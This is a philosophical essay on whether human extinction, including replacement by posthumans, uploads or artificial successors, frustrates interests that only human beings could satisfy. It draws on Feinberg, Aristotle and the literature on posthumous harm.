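# Does human extinction frustrate interests that only human beings could satisfy?

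## The claim and the cases that test it

Most people understand human extinction as the complete and permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, uses the name "existential ethics" for the philosophical study of whether extinction would be bad, and why, and says that the field has formed only over the past twenty years. Much of the work starts from the lives that extinction would prevent. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes a disagreement over whether only the welfare of those future lives matters, or whether something else does too, such as the final value of humanity (its value for its own sake, apart from its usefulness).

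According to the New Statesman (2020), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has proposed that some of the strongest reasons to prevent a disaster in the distant future may lie in the interests and concerns of people alive now. If he is right, it matters what those people have an interest in. If the goal is future welfare, almost any population that lives well could meet it, including one of happy machines, but an interest in there being human beings seems harder to satisfy.

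### A composer and her songs

A composer writes songs for human voices and wants people to sing them in a thousand years. Her hope is unlikely to be fulfilled but not absurd, since choirs still sing the songs of Hildegard of Bingen, who died in 1179. Suppose the last human being dies in 2500 and something else survives, which may have her scores and may even perform them. Has she got what she wanted?

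The claim that she has an interest here means more than that she has a wish. A being has an interest when it has a stake in how things go, so that its life or aims go better or worse depending on whether something happens. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described this as standing to gain or lose by an outcome. He admitted in a footnote that the definition is circular, because we probably have to know what an interest is before we can know what counts as gaining or losing, but he kept it because the word "stake" brings out the connection with risk.

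On Feinberg's account, even a very strong want may fail to create an interest. A football fan with no money on the match can want his team to win intensely and still, usually, have no interest in its winning. To create an interest, a want has to be deep-rooted and stable, and the person has to have a reasonable hope of its coming true and be able to influence whether it does. The composer's wish for her songs easily meets these conditions, since she has given her working life to them and can teach them and lodge copies in libraries. But she can hardly affect whether the species survives to the year 3000. Read strictly, Feinberg's last condition might leave her with an interest in the songs and only an idle wish about humanity. But people can't sing her songs unless there are people, and Feinberg also allows that someone whose own aims depend wholly on another's flourishing has an interest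 in that flourishing. So her interest in the singing seems to bring with it an interest in there being singers.

Her interest is human-directed, meaning that it is an interest in human beings existing, or doing something, in the future. The example supposes that she wants human beings to perform the music. If she cared only that somebody able to follow the music performed it, her interest would be role-directed. Anyone able to play the role could then satisfy it, and a machine with a good ear might be able to.

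An interest is satisfied when its object comes about and frustrated when it does not, whether or not anyone notices. This does not depend on what the composer feels. Feinberg distinguishes the disappointment that accompanies a real loss from a "loss" that consists only of disappointment. By the year 3000 the composer will have been dead for centuries and will feel neither kind of disappointment.

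### Replacement and extinction without successors

A successor is a being or population that exists after the last human and carries on some human role, descent, culture or capacity. Extinction that leaves successors is replacement. If there are no successors, the composer's case is easy, because nobody is left to sing. Scheffler seems to have this kind of ending in mind when he lists what would be lost: "No more beautiful singing or graceful dancing", and no more friendship or jokes (quoted in Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*). In that ending, human beings and singing disappear together, whereas after replacement there could still be beautiful singing without human beings.

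Torres has labels for these outcomes but has not used them consistently. In the magazine article *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) defined "terminal extinction" as the permanent disappearance of our species, with or without successors, and reserved "final extinction" for disappearance without successors. In the comments on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a Daily Nous post inviting philosophers to take a survey, Torres instead made the absence of successors a condition of "terminal extinction", and used "phyletic extinction" for the change of *Homo sapiens* into a new posthuman species. "Replacement" and "extinction without successors" are plainer terms and avoid this confusion.

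In the 2023 article, Torres counts as a "successor" anything that comes after us, including a machine that kills everyone and then makes only paperclips. Such a machine carries on almost nothing of human life, so it is hardly a successor on the narrower definition above, and the composer gains nothing from its existence on any view.

This distinction also matters outside philosophy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a risk analysis, treats the disappearance of a biological species and the destruction of humanity's future potential as different claims, because human descendants or other successors might continue civilization. It adds that anyone who counts successors as preserving humanity's prospects would have to define continuity. The composer's question is narrower, since she may grant that the future holds enormous promise and still ask whether it includes any human beings.

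### The argument

The argument that no successor can give her what she wants runs as follows.

1. Some people have interests in there being human beings in the future.
2. Nothing satisfies an interest unless the object of that interest comes about.
3. Events after a person's death can frustrate an interest that she had while alive.
4. Successors are not human.
5. So extinction frustrates these interests, whatever follows it.

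Step 1 is a claim about what people care about, and it can be true even if not everyone has the interest it describes. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay against letting AI replace humanity, rests its case on a preference for "my own kind", which it compares with preferring one's family to strangers who have similar traits. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) holds that it does not matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity disappears, yet finds it reasonable for people to want successors who will think about them and their work. That is close to the composer's wish, though it is less obvious that these successors would have to be human. Some people plainly lack the interest. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as loving humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish". If someone cares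 only about flourishing, replacement by flourishing successors would not frustrate his interests, and the argument does not apply to him.

Step 2 seems obvious, but it rules out the reply that the replacements might be so good, or so happy, that their existence makes up for the absence of people. Perhaps it would, but making up for a frustrated interest is not the same as satisfying it, just as a generous insurance payment for a destroyed house does not bring back the house.

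Philosophers dispute step 3. The usual defence, as *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* summarises it, is that a state of affairs after someone's death can frustrate a desire she had in life. *The interests of the dead* sets Feinberg, who thinks some interests survive their owner, against Ernest Partridge, who replies that after death there is no subject left to have any. The argument cannot get round this dispute. Once the last human has died, every human being who ever wanted there to be humans is dead too, so if step 3 fails there is nobody whose interest extinction frustrates. (An uploaded person who remembers having had the interest might be an exception.)

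Step 4 relies on a settled meaning for "human", and the word may not have one. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres points out that a superintelligence that wiped out our species would then count as humanity. Other definitions are much narrower, but even a narrow one can leave borderline cases. For now, "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*.

The conclusion in step 5 needs a restriction about time, because extinction can frustrate only interests that extend past the death of the last human. If people sing the composer's songs in 3000 and the species dies out in 3500, she has lost nothing. A wish for there to be human beings forever, on the other hand, will very likely be frustrated whatever anyone does, because, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*, human extinction will almost certainly happen eventually. The argument matters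 for the interests in between, which concern a future that humans could reach but might not.

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, all the badness lies in the process, so if everyone freely chose to have no children, there would be nothing bad about the species coming to an end. The composer would still have her complaint after a painless and voluntary ending, because it concerns what is missing in 3000, however it came to be missing. Her complaint also differs from the complaint that extinction would deprive the world of trillions of happy lives, because the loss belongs to her and to others who have actually lived. This leaves open how much her loss should weigh and whether replacement would be wrong all things considered.

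### Six cases

In each of the following cases, something replaces the people the composer had in mind. The cases differ in what connects the replacements to us.

In the mildest case, humans have distant descendants through ordinary evolution. Every child resembles its parents and no generation notices a change, but the final population may no longer belong to our species. This would take far longer than a thousand years, so the composer's date has to be much later. Lineage, an unbroken line of descent from parents to offspring, continues in this case, but the kind may change along the way, and it may be impossible to identify the last human. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not regard humanity as extinct here, or think that anything particularly bad had happened.

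Engineered posthumans would still descend from humans, but the change would happen faster. Torres describes a new species arising through genetic modification within one or two generations, perhaps with brains connected to the internet and bodies that do not age. The remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out. This could all happen well within the composer's thousand years. The case depends on *Homo sapiens* being gone, because Torres notes that posthumans might instead live alongside "legacy humans", who could still sing.

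Uploaded minds are not biological. Bostrom's definition, which Finneron-Burns quotes, describes an upload as a mind moved from a brain to a computer that emulates the same computational processes, keeping the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness if the transfer succeeds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if only such emulations remained, but does not settle the question. An upload is not anyone's child in the ordinary sense, but it might remember learning one of the composer's songs at school, which no posthuman born in 2900 could do.

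People build artificial minds that learn from human writing and music, and the human population then dwindles to nothing. These minds have neither human parents nor a human past. For a fair test, suppose that they are conscious, since many people would see little point in a performance that nobody experiences. Finneron-Burns imagines machines like these that have a culture, make scientific discoveries and feel emotions. The composer's songs would be part of the tradition that formed these minds, much as they would be for a human musician.

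Our works might be preserved by an unrelated species, one that neither descended from us nor was designed by us. Its members might come from another planet, or evolve on this one long after we have gone, and find an archive. The archive could even be in space. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records the idea that AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA there as a time capsule. If the finders learn to read the composer's scores and come to love them, she has an audience and performers who are not human.

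The last case uses the other half of that capsule, the stored DNA. Suppose that nobody is alive between 2500 and 2900, that machines then grow human beings from the DNA, and that by 3000 these people have found the songs and sing them. The human kind is then present without continuous human life. The case requires DNA, which is not a living human organism, because a capsule of frozen embryos would let someone say that human life had never quite ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) distinguishes reviving something whose vital activities have merely stopped from restoring life to something that has lost it, and argues that a frozen embryo, which can still resume those activities, is best thought of as alive.

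This case is a problem for step 5 as stated. Under what Torres calls a minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if there were humans at one time and none at some later time. So these humans went extinct in 2500, even though they came back four centuries later and satisfied the composer's interest by singing on the date she asked for. A defender of the argument can reply that "extinction" should mean permanent disappearance, in which case humans never went extinct and the conclusion stands. Or the defender can change the example. Some composers may also hope that each generation of singers will teach the songs to the next. Extinction in 2500 would frustrate that hope, and even a perfect performance in 3000 could not undo this.

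## Interests that come from being human and interests in there being humans

The composer wants there to be human singers in the year 3000. She also wants food, sleep and company, as nearly everyone does, because of the sort of animal she is. All of these could be described as "interests that depend on the kind of being humans are", but that description is ambiguous. It can refer to kind-derived interests, such as her interest in company, which she has because she is human, or to human-directed interests, such as her interest in the singing, which only human beings can satisfy.

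A need can be distinctively human without being one that only humans can meet, though people can easily infer the second from the first. Human bodies cannot make vitamin C and dogs' bodies can, so a sailor at risk of scurvy has an interest in fresh fruit that the ship's dog lacks. A lemon satisfies that interest whether a person or a machine picked it.

A being can also have an interest in there being humans that does not come from being human. Suppose that a nonhuman scholar on another planet has spent her life studying human choirs and is on her way to hear one. She has an interest in there being humans when she arrives. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine machines that outlast us and try to restart life from its chemical components, or to speed up evolution until beings like the extinct humans appear. If such machines can have interests, they would have an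 interest in there being humans, and it would come from their programming or from what they later learned.

An interest in company is harder to classify than an interest in lemons. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, which Lavazza and Vilaça use as their model, families buy humanoid robots as artificial friends for their children. A lonely child wants a friend because the child is human, but that doesn't tell us whether she wants a human friend or just somebody attentive to talk to and play with. The robot Klara may satisfy the second want, but she won't satisfy the first.

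### Aristotle on remaining a human being

It is an old idea that what is good for a being depends on what it is. Nussbaum (2012), in *Aristotle on human nature and the foundations of ethics*, opens with lines from Sophocles about human language, swift thought and "city-dwelling inclinations", and notes how often Aristotle brings up human nature when discussing ethics. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Aristotle held that a good human life fully develops the powers that separate us from other animals, above all the ability to shape our actions by reason.

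Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, draws out a consequence of this while discussing a puzzle about friendship. We wish our friends the greatest goods, and being a god would be among the greatest. But gods are so far above human beings that friendship between them is impossible, so anyone whose wish came true would lose the friend. Aristotle answers that you wish your friend well for his own sake, which means that he must remain the sort of being he is. You wish him the greatest goods only "so long as he remains a man". (He adds that you may not wish him all of them even then, since everyone wishes good things most of all for himself.)

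Aristotle later applies a similar thought to oneself. He says that nobody would choose to possess the whole world if they first had to become someone else. He adds in passing that God possesses the good even now, and the point seems to be that this does not help you. If you turned into a god, there might be one more happy god, but you would not be there to enjoy it.

These two conditions differ slightly, since your friend has to stay human and you have to stay yourself. Aristotle says that the thinking part of a man seems to be the man himself more than any other part. An uploaded mind that kept thinking your thoughts might therefore still be you without being human.

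The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related modern claim in *Humanity's End*, that some values are relative to a species. If he is right, something could be valuable to a human being but worthless to a posthuman. The bioethicist T. F. Murphy, whom Lavazza and Vilaça quote, similarly says that what is good for us need not be good for bacteria or viruses, "either in degree or kind".

If all of this is true, it might give the composer a good reason to refuse to become posthuman, because the goods on offer would not be good for her. But it limits only what can count as good for her, not who or what could provide it. Aristotle thinks that the gods have given humans the greatest benefits, so he can hardly think that only humans satisfy human interests. It also doesn't follow that other kinds of beings have nothing in common with us. If the human good lies in shaping one's actions by reason, an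 artificial mind that could do this might have a similar good of its own.

### Loss and frustration

When a catastrophe ends the human species, it usually frustrates the interests that people alive at the time have because they are human. A woman of thirty who dies in it, for example, had an interest in many more years of food, friends and work, and she doesn't get them. Her own death frustrates these interests, so she would have missed the same years if the catastrophe had killed her but spared a million people on another continent.

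Extinction does threaten a further interest of the last few people, their interest in company. Aristotle says that no one would choose the whole world on condition of being alone, since it is human nature to live with others. By living together he means sharing in discussion and thought, not merely feeding in the same place as cattle do. Machines could feed the last human being well, but she would lack that kind of company unless they could also talk with her in the way she needed. That lack would end when she died.

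The people who would have come later are in a different position, because an interest needs a being to have it and they will never exist. A boy born in 2600 would have needed company, but if humans die out before then, he is never born and so never lacks it. Similarly, when a couple decide to have no children, no child goes without toys as a result.

If extinction prevents people from being born, the absence of the friendships they would have had is better called a loss than a frustration of interests. Something good would have existed and now does not, but nobody has an interest that goes unmet. There could be so many of these friendships that the loss is enormous, and it might even be the worst thing about extinction.

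Someone might reply that the boy already has interests, merely as a possible person. But for each child people conceived last year, they could have conceived any of a vast number of others, so nearly all possible children's interests would go unmet even if the species continued. Someone might instead say that humanity itself has the interest. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have value for their own sake, but something can have value without having interests. It would be bad if a great painting burned, but it would not be bad for the painting, which has no aims and no life to go better or worse. Anyone who thinks that humanity has interests of its own, beyond those of people, needs a further argument.

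The difference between loss and frustration matters for replacement, because later gains might make up for a loss. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a dispute between Kraut and Murphy. Kraut argues that we should keep humanity going indefinitely because the benefits of human life may be so great. Murphy replies that these benefits, however distinctive, are not reasons to perpetuate them. He adds that Kraut's reasoning could support extinction if we became able to give our descendants greater goods by moving them away from human nature. This seems right as a reply to anyone who objects to extinction only because the benefits would be missing. Such a person ought to welcome successors who would enjoy more of them, but the composer does not have that reason to welcome them.

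Most interests that come from being human concern how one's own life goes, so nobody who comes later can satisfy them, human or not. Giving a machine the electricity it needs satisfies the machine's interest, but a woman who dies at thirty still loses her remaining years. Human descendants can't make up for such losses either. A good dinner in 2600 does nothing for someone who went hungry in 2500. These interests therefore give no reason to prefer human descendants to other successors. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can frustrate an interest after its owner has died, but an interest in one's own dinner is a poor candidate on any view.

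### The dispute over artificial successors

Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors only as a fallback, in case climate change or an incurable virus makes human extinction unavoidable. Some successors would be humanoid robots modelled on particular people. Each would receive a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, along with character traits extracted from that person's history. Others would not be based on particular people. An algorithm would choose their shared traits, which Lavazza and Vilaça expect to include rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate everything that humans appreciate.

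If the robots acquired that last trait, they might come to want music and company much as we do. The design would then have copied some interests that come from being human into another kind of being. But these would still be new interests belonging to new beings, and satisfying a robot's interest in company would not satisfy ours.

It is less clear that human norms would apply to such beings. A reviewer asked Lavazza and Vilaça whether artificial entities might have different ideas about what is right or valuable, and whether creating them would be desirable for them or only for us. They answered in a footnote that perpetuating value on Earth can be considered objectively good for every conceivable entity. They added that the successors' outlook might not differ much from that of humans, who also did not choose to exist.

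According to Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Walter Glannon raised related doubts in a commentary, asking whether value could emerge from creating successor beings at all, and whether beings without our "freedom to fall" would really be superior to fallible humans. They reply that the successors would still be fallible, since they would have to cope with one another and with an unpredictable environment. They also doubt that the successors would be categorically distinct from us, and cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 closely resembled randomly sampled human participants on a personality questionnaire and in tests of trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation. The experiment is weak evidence about interests, because a chatbot can answer a questionnaire as a sociable person would without needing company.

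In the same reply, Lavazza and Vilaça accept that human normative concepts would not apply to totally different entities, and that no "view from nowhere" provides a universal model of normativity. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote, unless "every entity we can conceive of" excludes totally different ones. Their best defence is that people would build the successors from human concepts, so the successors would not be totally different. But that makes the proposal depend on how closely the successors resemble us. The less they resemble us, the harder it would be to tell whether they were preserving what we value or only living well by some standard of their own. Living well by their own standard would not guarantee that there were any human singers among them.

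The other main disagreement is about consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça think that their robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, and that they would preserve only part of the value of a human world. They still consider the robots worth making, partly because the robots could behave morally and might one day restart sentient life. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, though he grants that it could be wise to have such robots as insurance against it. His deeper doubt is about how much value the robots would preserve.

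Erler allows that an unconscious system might count as the continuation of a particular person. This would require that memories, beliefs and desires consist in what they do, not how they feel, and that a person survives as long as enough connections hold between such states over time. He is not fully persuaded by these assumptions. But even if they are true, he thinks few people would choose extra years in the condition of a sleepwalker, in which they might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or complete an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He is equally doubtful about a world full of unconscious systems like DeepMind's AlphaZero that advance science and culture with no conscious observer to notice.

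Replying to him in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) agree that a "zombie" AI, which carries out orders without consciousness, would not preserve the value that human beings have. They fall back on the claim that successors could look after the human heritage and create new forms of life capable of consciousness. They also suggest hybrids of digital devices and lab-grown brain tissue. On this version, the unconscious successors are mainly caretakers, and most of the value would come only with later, conscious beings.

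All three ask how much value would survive. The answer does not settle whose interests would be satisfied, because something of little value can still satisfy an interest. If a novelist wants her book finished and doesn't mind who finishes it, an unconscious machine can give her what she wants, even if Erler is right that a book without readers is worth very little. Consciousness matters to her interest only if she also wants readers.

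Erler describes one outcome that could satisfy kind-derived interests while frustrating human-directed ones. Suppose that conscious AI systems could continue the lives of the people they replaced. Humanity would disappear but those individuals would survive, and he calls this a "benign" form of extinction. People who had wanted more years, more friends and more work could have them, provided that they still wanted such things after the change. But someone who had wanted there to be human beings in the year 3000 would not get her wish, even if she were still alive then.

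### From human nature to human singers

The argument that no successor can satisfy certain interests therefore depends on human-directed interests. Its first step is that some people have such interests. Facts about human nature may help explain why this is true, but they cannot replace that step.

Aristotle observes that poets dote on their poems as if they were their children. He thinks this is because everyone loves existence, we exist by being active, and a work is in a sense its maker in activity. He also says that parents love their children as a part of themselves, and he describes mothers who hand their children over to others to raise and are content to see them prosper, even if the children give them nothing in return. If people are naturally inclined to care in this way about their work and their children, it isn't surprising that a composer comes to care about singers who will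 live long after her.

However, an inclination that comes from human nature need not be directed at human beings. Whatever first led people to love their offspring, adoptive parents love children who are not their offspring, and many people love their cats. A mother who is content when her child prospers might be just as content if the child prospered as a posthuman, although Aristotle would deny that this was still good for the child. Human nature might just as easily have given the composer a role-directed interest in her songs.

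## Whether an interest can be frustrated after its bearer has died

By the year 3000 the composer will have been dead for about nine centuries. Anyone who thinks that the lack of singers frustrates her interest has to explain how anything could be bad for her when she no longer exists.

### Whose interests are at stake

Many other people are in her position. Some died long ago, such as medieval masons who worked on cathedrals they knew they would never see finished. Others are alive now, and Scheffler's thought experiments about the end of humanity concern them. The last generations differ slightly, because they might see the end coming. Suppose that everyone becomes infertile in 2450. A woman of thirty in 2480 can be sure that nobody will be singing in 3000. She may also want children, and that interest is frustrated while she is alive.

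Her wish about the year 3000 still concerns a time after her death, though, and a sceptic can say that only knowing there will be no singers hurts her, not their absence. A man who died in 2449 would not have known, but the singers he wanted would be just as absent. So whether an interest can be frustrated after its bearer has died is as much a problem for the last generations as for everyone else.

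Giving the interest to humanity, which outlives each of us, avoids the problem of a dead bearer only if humanity can have interests. A painting has none, however valuable it is. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) explains that mere things lack interests because interests must be made out of wishes, urges, aims or at least latent tendencies, and mere things have none of these.

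Feinberg also denies that a whole species can have rights. He thinks that the beings who can have rights are exactly those who have or can have interests, so on his view a species as such has no interests, though its members may. People can form aims together, as when a government pursues a policy long after the ministers who chose it have retired, but *Homo sapiens* has no government and no procedure for adopting aims. Even if humanity did have an interest in continuing, humanity would no longer exist once that interest had failed, so we would still have to ask, as with the composer, whether an interest can be frustrated after its bearer is gone.

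### People who might never exist

Some philosophers think that even a boy who would have been born in 2600, but never is, could have a complaint.

Finneron-Burns argued against this in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She works within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle, so the lower value of an empty world does not count. Finneron-Burns argues that the boy can have no such reason, because if we follow a principle that permits us not to create him, he never exists and the principle never burdens him. She adds that existence is not an interest, since a person has to exist before having any interests. She still thinks that extinction can be wrong, for instance because it would kill living people early.

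Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that she considers only our interest in avoiding burdens and overlooks our interest in receiving benefits. They draw on a late paper by Derek Parfit, who held that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. If Parfit is right, we do not make the boy worse off by not creating him, but we fail to do something that would have been good for him. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why contractualists should ignore this.

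Beard and Kaczmarek also compare a possible happy child with one whose life would contain almost nothing but suffering. It seems that we could wrong the suffering child by creating it. Its complaint would be about the life it has to lead, not existence as such, and they think the happy child's interest is likewise in a life. The two cases are not quite parallel, because the suffering child would exist to complain, while a happy child we never create would not. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we are ignoring the interests of the person who, in the other possible outcome, is glad to be alive. This reply only helps if gladness in an outcome that never happens can support a complaint in the one that does, and Finneron-Burns would deny that.

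Finneron-Burns also worries that if possible people could object to being left out, they might be able to object to nearly every principle, because almost anything we do affects who comes into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the claims of possible people could weigh less than those of people who actually exist. They concede that none of their arguments would force an unwilling contractualist to change position.

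The composer's complaint does not depend on which side is right, because she actually lived and the complaint is about an aim she had. It might even be a problem for her if Beard and Kaczmarek were right. If a possible person can have a claim to a good life, possible posthumans and artificial minds with good lives ahead of them would seem to have the same kind of claim, and there might be far more of them than possible human beings.

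### A promise to the dead

Suppose the composer, on her deathbed, hands a friend the only copy of her last songs. He promises to take them to a library, and she dies content. That evening he burns them and never tells anyone.

According to Hauskeller (2017), George Pitcher begins his defence of posthumous harm in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) by claiming that we can wrong the dead, and supports this with the example of a promise. Most people would say that a man who breaks his promise to a woman after her death has wronged her. It seems less controversial that we can wrong dead people than that we can harm them. According to *Posthumous harms*, many people believe both, and regard broken deathbed promises and overturned projects as evils that the dead suffer.

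The friend's act might be wrong without harming her, however. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, points out that we could explain what is wrong with such acts in other ways, for example by saying that someone broke a promise or interfered with another person's property without consent. He lists Ernest Partridge as a philosopher who accepts that we can wrong the dead but denies that we can harm them. (*The interests of the dead* reads Partridge as denying even that the living have responsibilities to the dead, on the ground that it is absurd to say "We owe X to P, and there is no P".)

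These other explanations hardly apply to the composer in the case of extinction, since nobody promised her that human beings would exist in the year 3000. If a comet kills everyone, there may be no wrongdoer. Feinberg allows for this when he says that nature or bad luck can defeat an interest, although only human beings can "invade" one. He thinks harm in the usual legal sense requires such an invasion. The argument about successors therefore has to rest on the defeat of her interest, whether or not anybody has wronged her.

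Misfortunes that living people never notice give a better reason to think that interests can be frustrated after death. Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers as a result. It is hard to deny that this is a misfortune for him. If it is, something can be bad for people without changing their experiences, so we cannot dismiss posthumous misfortunes merely because nobody feels them.

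The friend might instead have burned the songs an hour before the composer died, while she slept in the next room. If this would have been a misfortune for her, it would be strange if he could make it harmless by waiting until she was dead. Either way, she dies believing that the songs are safe, and they are ash by the next morning. Heathwood quotes a similar comparison from Aristotle, who remarks that people think good and evil exist for a dead man as much as for a living man who is unaware of them. Aristotle's examples include honours and the fortunes of descendants, though he also thought that these affect the dead much less than the living.

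Pitcher and Feinberg explain these misfortunes in terms of desires. Feinberg gave his version in *Harm to Others* (1984), and Heathwood calls it the standard account. If a man wants his family to cremate him and they bury him instead, his desire is frustrated, and on the standard account this harms him even though he is already dead. The composer's desire for singers in the year 3000 is frustrated in the same way if there are none.

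### Who suffers the harm, and when

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. The same reasoning seems to apply to everything that happens after we die. Harm needs a victim, and the composer no longer exists in the year 3000.

The principle behind this objection has to be that nothing can be bad in itself for people at a time when they don't exist. A principle that required people to exist when the cause of their misfortune occurs would be too strong. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child will be born two years later, and the dumping may well harm that child.

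Pitcher answers that the victim is the composer as she was when alive. "The dead composer" could refer to what is left in her grave, which nothing the friend does to a manuscript affects. But it could also refer to the woman who wrote the songs and trusted him with them, and Pitcher would say that he harmed her. According to Hauskeller, Pitcher calls the first the "post-mortem person" and the second the "ante-mortem person".

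Feinberg reached the same view only after trying a different one. In the 1970s he suggested that a person's interests could survive death and be the true subjects of harm. By 1984 he thought this was a mistake, because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right". On his later view, the composer had her interest while she was alive, and it does not need a bearer after she dies.

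If the victim is the living composer, she presumably suffers the harm while she is alive and has the desire. The Prindle Institute raises the worry that a decision made today would then have to make somebody worse off in the past, and backwards causation seems unbelievable.

Defenders reply that later events can settle what was true earlier without causing anything to change. Heathwood imagines that Mia smokes what she announces will be her last cigarette, then smokes another five years later. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, but it does nothing to the earlier one. Similarly, if humans die out in 2500, a girl born in 2026 was born 474 years before the end, although nobody at her birth could have known it. Feinberg says that a posthumous harm was there all along in this sense. On this view, when the composer finished her best song, she was already someone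 whose hope would fail.

James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, accepts that such backward dependence is usually innocent but thinks that defenders still have to show that it is innocent in the case of harm. Heathwood answers in two steps. First, the later event makes it true that the earlier desire failed, which everyone should accept. Second, if having a desire that fails is itself a harm at the time of the desire, the person was harmed then, without any strange causation. This seems to answer the objection about causation, but the second step assumes that having a desire that fails is a harm, which many critics doubt.

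There are other answers to the timing question, but each has a problem. One is that the composer suffers the harm in 3000, when the singing fails to happen. This fits the ordinary thought that you don't get what you want until it occurs, but by then the composer no longer exists. It also gives an implausible result when a desire forms after the event it concerns. Heathwood's example is a new baseball fan, Fabienne, who learns that the Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won it. They lost. If the harm occurs at the time of the event, the loss was already bad for her in 2018, when she had no interest in baseball.

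One could also say that the harm happens at no time. Heathwood notes that this cannot be true of all harms, since a headache is bad for you while you have it, and that making an exception only for posthumous harms looks arbitrary.

Raymond Belliotti instead distinguishes a person from that person's life, meaning a biography that can continue after death. A biographer of the composer might include what became of her songs after she died. Belliotti thinks that such later events can reduce the value of a life, but he denies that they harm the person, because there is no longer anyone to harm. On his view, extinction could make the composer's life a sadder story without harming her.

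### Unmet desires that harm nobody

Some philosophers reject posthumous harm because they think an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. Shelly Kagan asks how something could really benefit a person if it never "touches" her. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves, have to agree that nothing after death can harm us.

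This view has implications that are hard to accept. Hedonists have to say that Nagel's betrayed man is no worse off for the betrayal, and that nothing bad happened to the composer even if her friend burned the songs while she was still alive. They also have trouble with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Many people think they would be better off really doing these things, even if they couldn't tell the difference.

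The composer wanted human beings to sing her songs in the year 3000. If they don't, she did not get what she wanted, even if the hedonists are right. Hedonism is a theory about what makes her life go well, so it implies only that her unmet desire was not bad for her.

Parfit gives an example that supports, even for people who are not hedonists, the view that fulfilling a person's desire may not improve their life. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. Parfit's desire has been fulfilled, but it is not plausible that this makes his life go better. It seems equally implausible that the stranger's death would have harmed Parfit.

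Feinberg draws a similar distinction in *Harm and Self-Interest*. Someone who sees a hit-and-run driver knock down a stranger may be very unhappy about it, but the driver has not harmed the witness's own interests. But when a parent has a strong and lasting desire for a child's well-being, someone who maims the child harms the parent too.

Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life. Another suggestion is to count only aims, meaning things a person acts to bring about. On either suggestion, the composer's wish about her songs looks like the right kind of desire, since they are her life's work. A less clear case is a man who reads an article about the far future, warmly hopes that there will still be human beings in it, and does nothing more about it. If humanity dies out, his hope fails just as hers does. But his relation to humanity in 3000 is roughly the same as Parfit's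 to the stranger, so extinction may be no misfortune for him.

Mark Overvold would exclude the composer too. He proposes that your welfare depends only on desires for events that can't occur at a time unless you exist at that time, which rules out everything after your death. Heathwood explains that some philosophers find posthumous harm so implausible that they adjust their theory of welfare to avoid it. This is a fair way to proceed, but a theory adjusted for this reason can't provide independent evidence against posthumous harm.

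A separate problem is that the dead no longer want anything. Richard Brandt describes a six-year-old boy who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If he no longer wants to go when he turns fifty, nobody would think missing the ride is bad for him. The composer has no wishes in the year 3000 either, so perhaps we can ignore her earlier wish too.

The obvious difference is that the son changed his mind and the composer did not. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because we could still ignore the roller coaster if the son had lost the desire through a blow to the head. Another reply is that many desires depend on their own continuation, as I may want to go for a walk this evening only if I still feel like it then. The composer's wish isn't like this, since she knows she will be dead and wants the singing anyway. But Heathwood imagines the six-year-old insisting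 that he wants the ride even if he no longer wants it at fifty. Missing the ride still seems to do him no harm.

A more promising reply is that the ignored desire does involve a harm, but the harm is in the past and no longer gives anyone a reason to act. An example from Parfit makes this seem less strange. A patient learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, which he has forgotten, or will have one painful hour tomorrow. He will naturally hope he had the ten hours yesterday, although that is much more pain.

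If this is right, posthumous harm may be real but hardly matter. Someone deciding in 2499 whether to preserve the human species could discount the harm to the composer because it is past. The harm to people alive today is harder to discount. If they suffer it for as long as they have the desire, part of it is still to come, and someone who acts now to bring about extinction in 2500 would add to it. Besides, it is doubtful that the preference for pain to be in the past rather than the future extends to other people's misfortunes or to failures that nobody feels.

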